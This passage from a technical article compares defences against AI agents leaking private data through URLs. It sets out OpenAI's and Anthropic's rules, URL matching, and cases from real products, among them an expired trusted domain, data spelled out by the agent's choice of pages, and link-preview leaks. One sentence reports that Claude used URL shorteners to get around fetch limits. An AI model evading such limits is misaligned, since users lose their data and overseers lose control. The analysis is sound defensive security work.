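Willison's collection contains two cases that support OpenAI's doubts about such lists, though neither involves a redirect. Salesforce's list of trusted image sources included a domain that had expired. Researchers registered it and showed that Salesforce's agent would send them customer data. The default list in Google's coding tool Antigravity included webhook.site, where anyone can set up an address and read the requests that arrive. OpenAI's rule would have caught both, because a URL with newly added private data wouldn't be in the index, whatever its domain.

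The argument about false alarms is weaker, because OpenAI's rule also produces them. A page published a few minutes ago or a document shared by an unlisted link may be safe but missing from the index. The post gives no figures on how often users see the warning. But the warning concerns a specific address and danger, so the user has something to check. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT may show the user the information it would send, and that the same mechanism covers navigation in Atlas and searches in its Deep Research tool.

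OpenAI introduced the rule long after the leak was reported. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, by a researcher who reported the leak to OpenAI in early 2023, a first check followed that December but was missing from the macOS and iOS apps. The researcher calls the new rule a significant improvement but sees two remaining problems: OpenAI's developers have to remember to use it in each product, and an attacker whose site already has enough indexed pages can still learn something from which of them the agent opens. OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges the second problem.

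Paul exploited that second problem in Claude, using indexed pages instead of links. Embrace The Red suggests caching each page for a few minutes, or refusing to visit the same URL twice in a session, so that an attacker can't reuse a small set of pages to spell out a long message. Either measure would reduce the leak, and caching would hardly inconvenience anyone.

### When two URLs count as the same

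Both rules look up a URL u in a set S. Anthropic's S contains the addresses in the conversation, and OpenAI's contains the addresses in the index. A harness can do the lookup in two ways. Exact matching admits u only if the identical string is in S. Canonical matching admits u if N(u) = N(s) for some s in S, where N is the canonicalizer.

Some developers will be tempted by a third way, which is to ignore the query because it so often contains only tracking codes. The table compares all three for a user who has supplied `https://library.example/reports?page=2`:

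| URL the model requests | Exact | Canonical | Ignoring the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://library.example/reports?page=2` | Admits | Admits | Admits |
| `https://Library.example:443/reports?page=2` | Refuses | Admits | Admits |
| `https://library.example/reports?page=2#summary` | Refuses | Admits | Admits |
| `https://library.example/reports?page=3` | Refuses | Refuses | Admits |
| `https://library.example/Reports?page=2` | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

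The second and third URLs produce the same request as the first, so refusing them adds no protection. If the model tidies the spelling of a link the user has just pasted, exact matching can stop the agent from opening it. This is annoying but safe, and the model can usually try again with the original URL.

Nobody supplied the fourth URL, but a harness that ignores the query string when comparing URLs will accept it. The harness will also accept any other query string the model might write, including one that contains the user's home address, so the rule no longer prevents the leak it was meant to stop.

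Canonical matching has a milder version of this problem. RFC 3986 treats the paths `/~user` and `/%7Euser` as equivalent, but WHATWG does not. If the user supplied the first and the harness fetches the second, the agent may have opened an address that nobody gave it. Dropping a final slash or sorting the parameters carries a greater risk of this.

The string that the harness sends matters as much as the comparison. If the harness compares canonical forms but forwards the URL as the model spelled it, the model's choice among equivalent spellings can carry information to the server. Sending only N(u) prevents this, because all equivalent spellings become one string. Where rewriting would break a signed link, the harness can send its stored copy of the supplied URL, provided it has already refused any URL with an irregular scheme, userinfo, host or port.

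A harness that collects addresses from a conversation also has to find them in ordinary prose. If a user's sentence ends with a link and a full stop, the harness must decide whether the full stop is part of the URL. It is safer to extract each URL once, store it as a separate item with its source, and compare whole URLs than to search the conversation for the requested string. A string search is quick to implement, but it would count `https://library.example/rep` as supplied even if the user had given only a longer address that starts with those characters.

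OpenAI's post refers to "this exact URL", which suggests strict matching. Anthropic's documentation says that a URL must have appeared before, but doesn't define when two spellings count as the same URL. An auditor can test this with the rows of the table above. For agents that can see private data, exact matching is the better default, with canonical matching only for spellings that the chosen standard declares equivalent.

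### What each rule blocks and what it costs

The table compares the chat app's current rule and OpenAI's rule with a plain list of trusted sites. The entry for links the user pastes into ChatGPT is based on Embrace The Red's understanding that ChatGPT treats them as safe for the rest of the chat.

| Situation | Trusted sites | Anthropic's chat rule | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model adds private data to a URL on an unknown site | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses or warns |
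| Model adds private data to a URL on a trusted site | Admits | Refuses | Refuses or warns |
| Ordinary link in a fetched page | Depends on the site | Refuses, unless the user or a search also supplied it | Admits if indexed |
| Private link that the user pastes | Depends on the site | Admits | Admits |
| Data encoded in the choice of pages | Possible on any site where an attacker can see visits | Possible among search results | Possible among indexed pages |

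Redirects are less of a problem for these two rules than for a list of trusted sites. To abuse a redirect on a trusted site, an attacker normally needs the model to write a new URL on that site containing the destination or the private data. Both rules block that URL because it is new. If an admitted URL redirects elsewhere, the server wrote the new address, which can only include data the server already has. The harness still has to check the host at every hop, and limits on the fetch tool should also apply to the final address. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used URL shorteners to get around some of these limits.

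Both rules make private links harder to open. Many services share a document through a URL with a long random code, and anyone with the URL can open it. Such a link normally isn't in a public index, so ChatGPT will warn about it unless the user entered it. Anthropic's API refuses URLs that appear to contain a password or key, unless the credential appears in the system prompt or the text of a user's message. An agent that finds a private link in an e-mail through a tool may therefore be unable to open it. The API's limit of 250 characters also rules out many signed links. These refusals are reasonable, since software can't easily distinguish a legitimate access code from a stolen one, but users who work mainly with shared documents will often run into them.

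Neither rule replaces the host checks. An attacker can add a link to a page that the agent will fetch, and that link may point to an internal address or be one that two parsers read differently. With the API's default settings, the link counts as supplied. Anthropic's tool separately refuses private addresses, and a developer who builds a similar rule needs the same protection.

The rules also apply only where a developer has installed them, and the fetch tool is rarely the only component that makes requests. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram load link previews automatically. If an agent writes a link containing private data into a chat, the preview can send the data before anyone clicks. Willison's collection includes two similar leaks. Notion's agent had a search tool that accepted a full URL as a query, and Microsoft's Copilot Cowork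 could send the user an e-mail containing an image from an outside server. An auditor should list every component that may load an address the model wrote, including those in third-party apps.

In June 2026, OpenAI released Lockdown Mode for people at higher risk. It limits the outgoing requests that could carry data to an attacker. Willison approves of it because the limits don't rely on a model's judgment, but concludes that ChatGPT's default settings can't offer robust protection against a determined attacker. Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, says the mode isn't meant for everyone because it makes ChatGPT less useful. Anthropic similarly suggests that developers concerned about exfiltration through its fetch tool consider limiting the number of fetches, restricting the tool to known domains, or turning it off.
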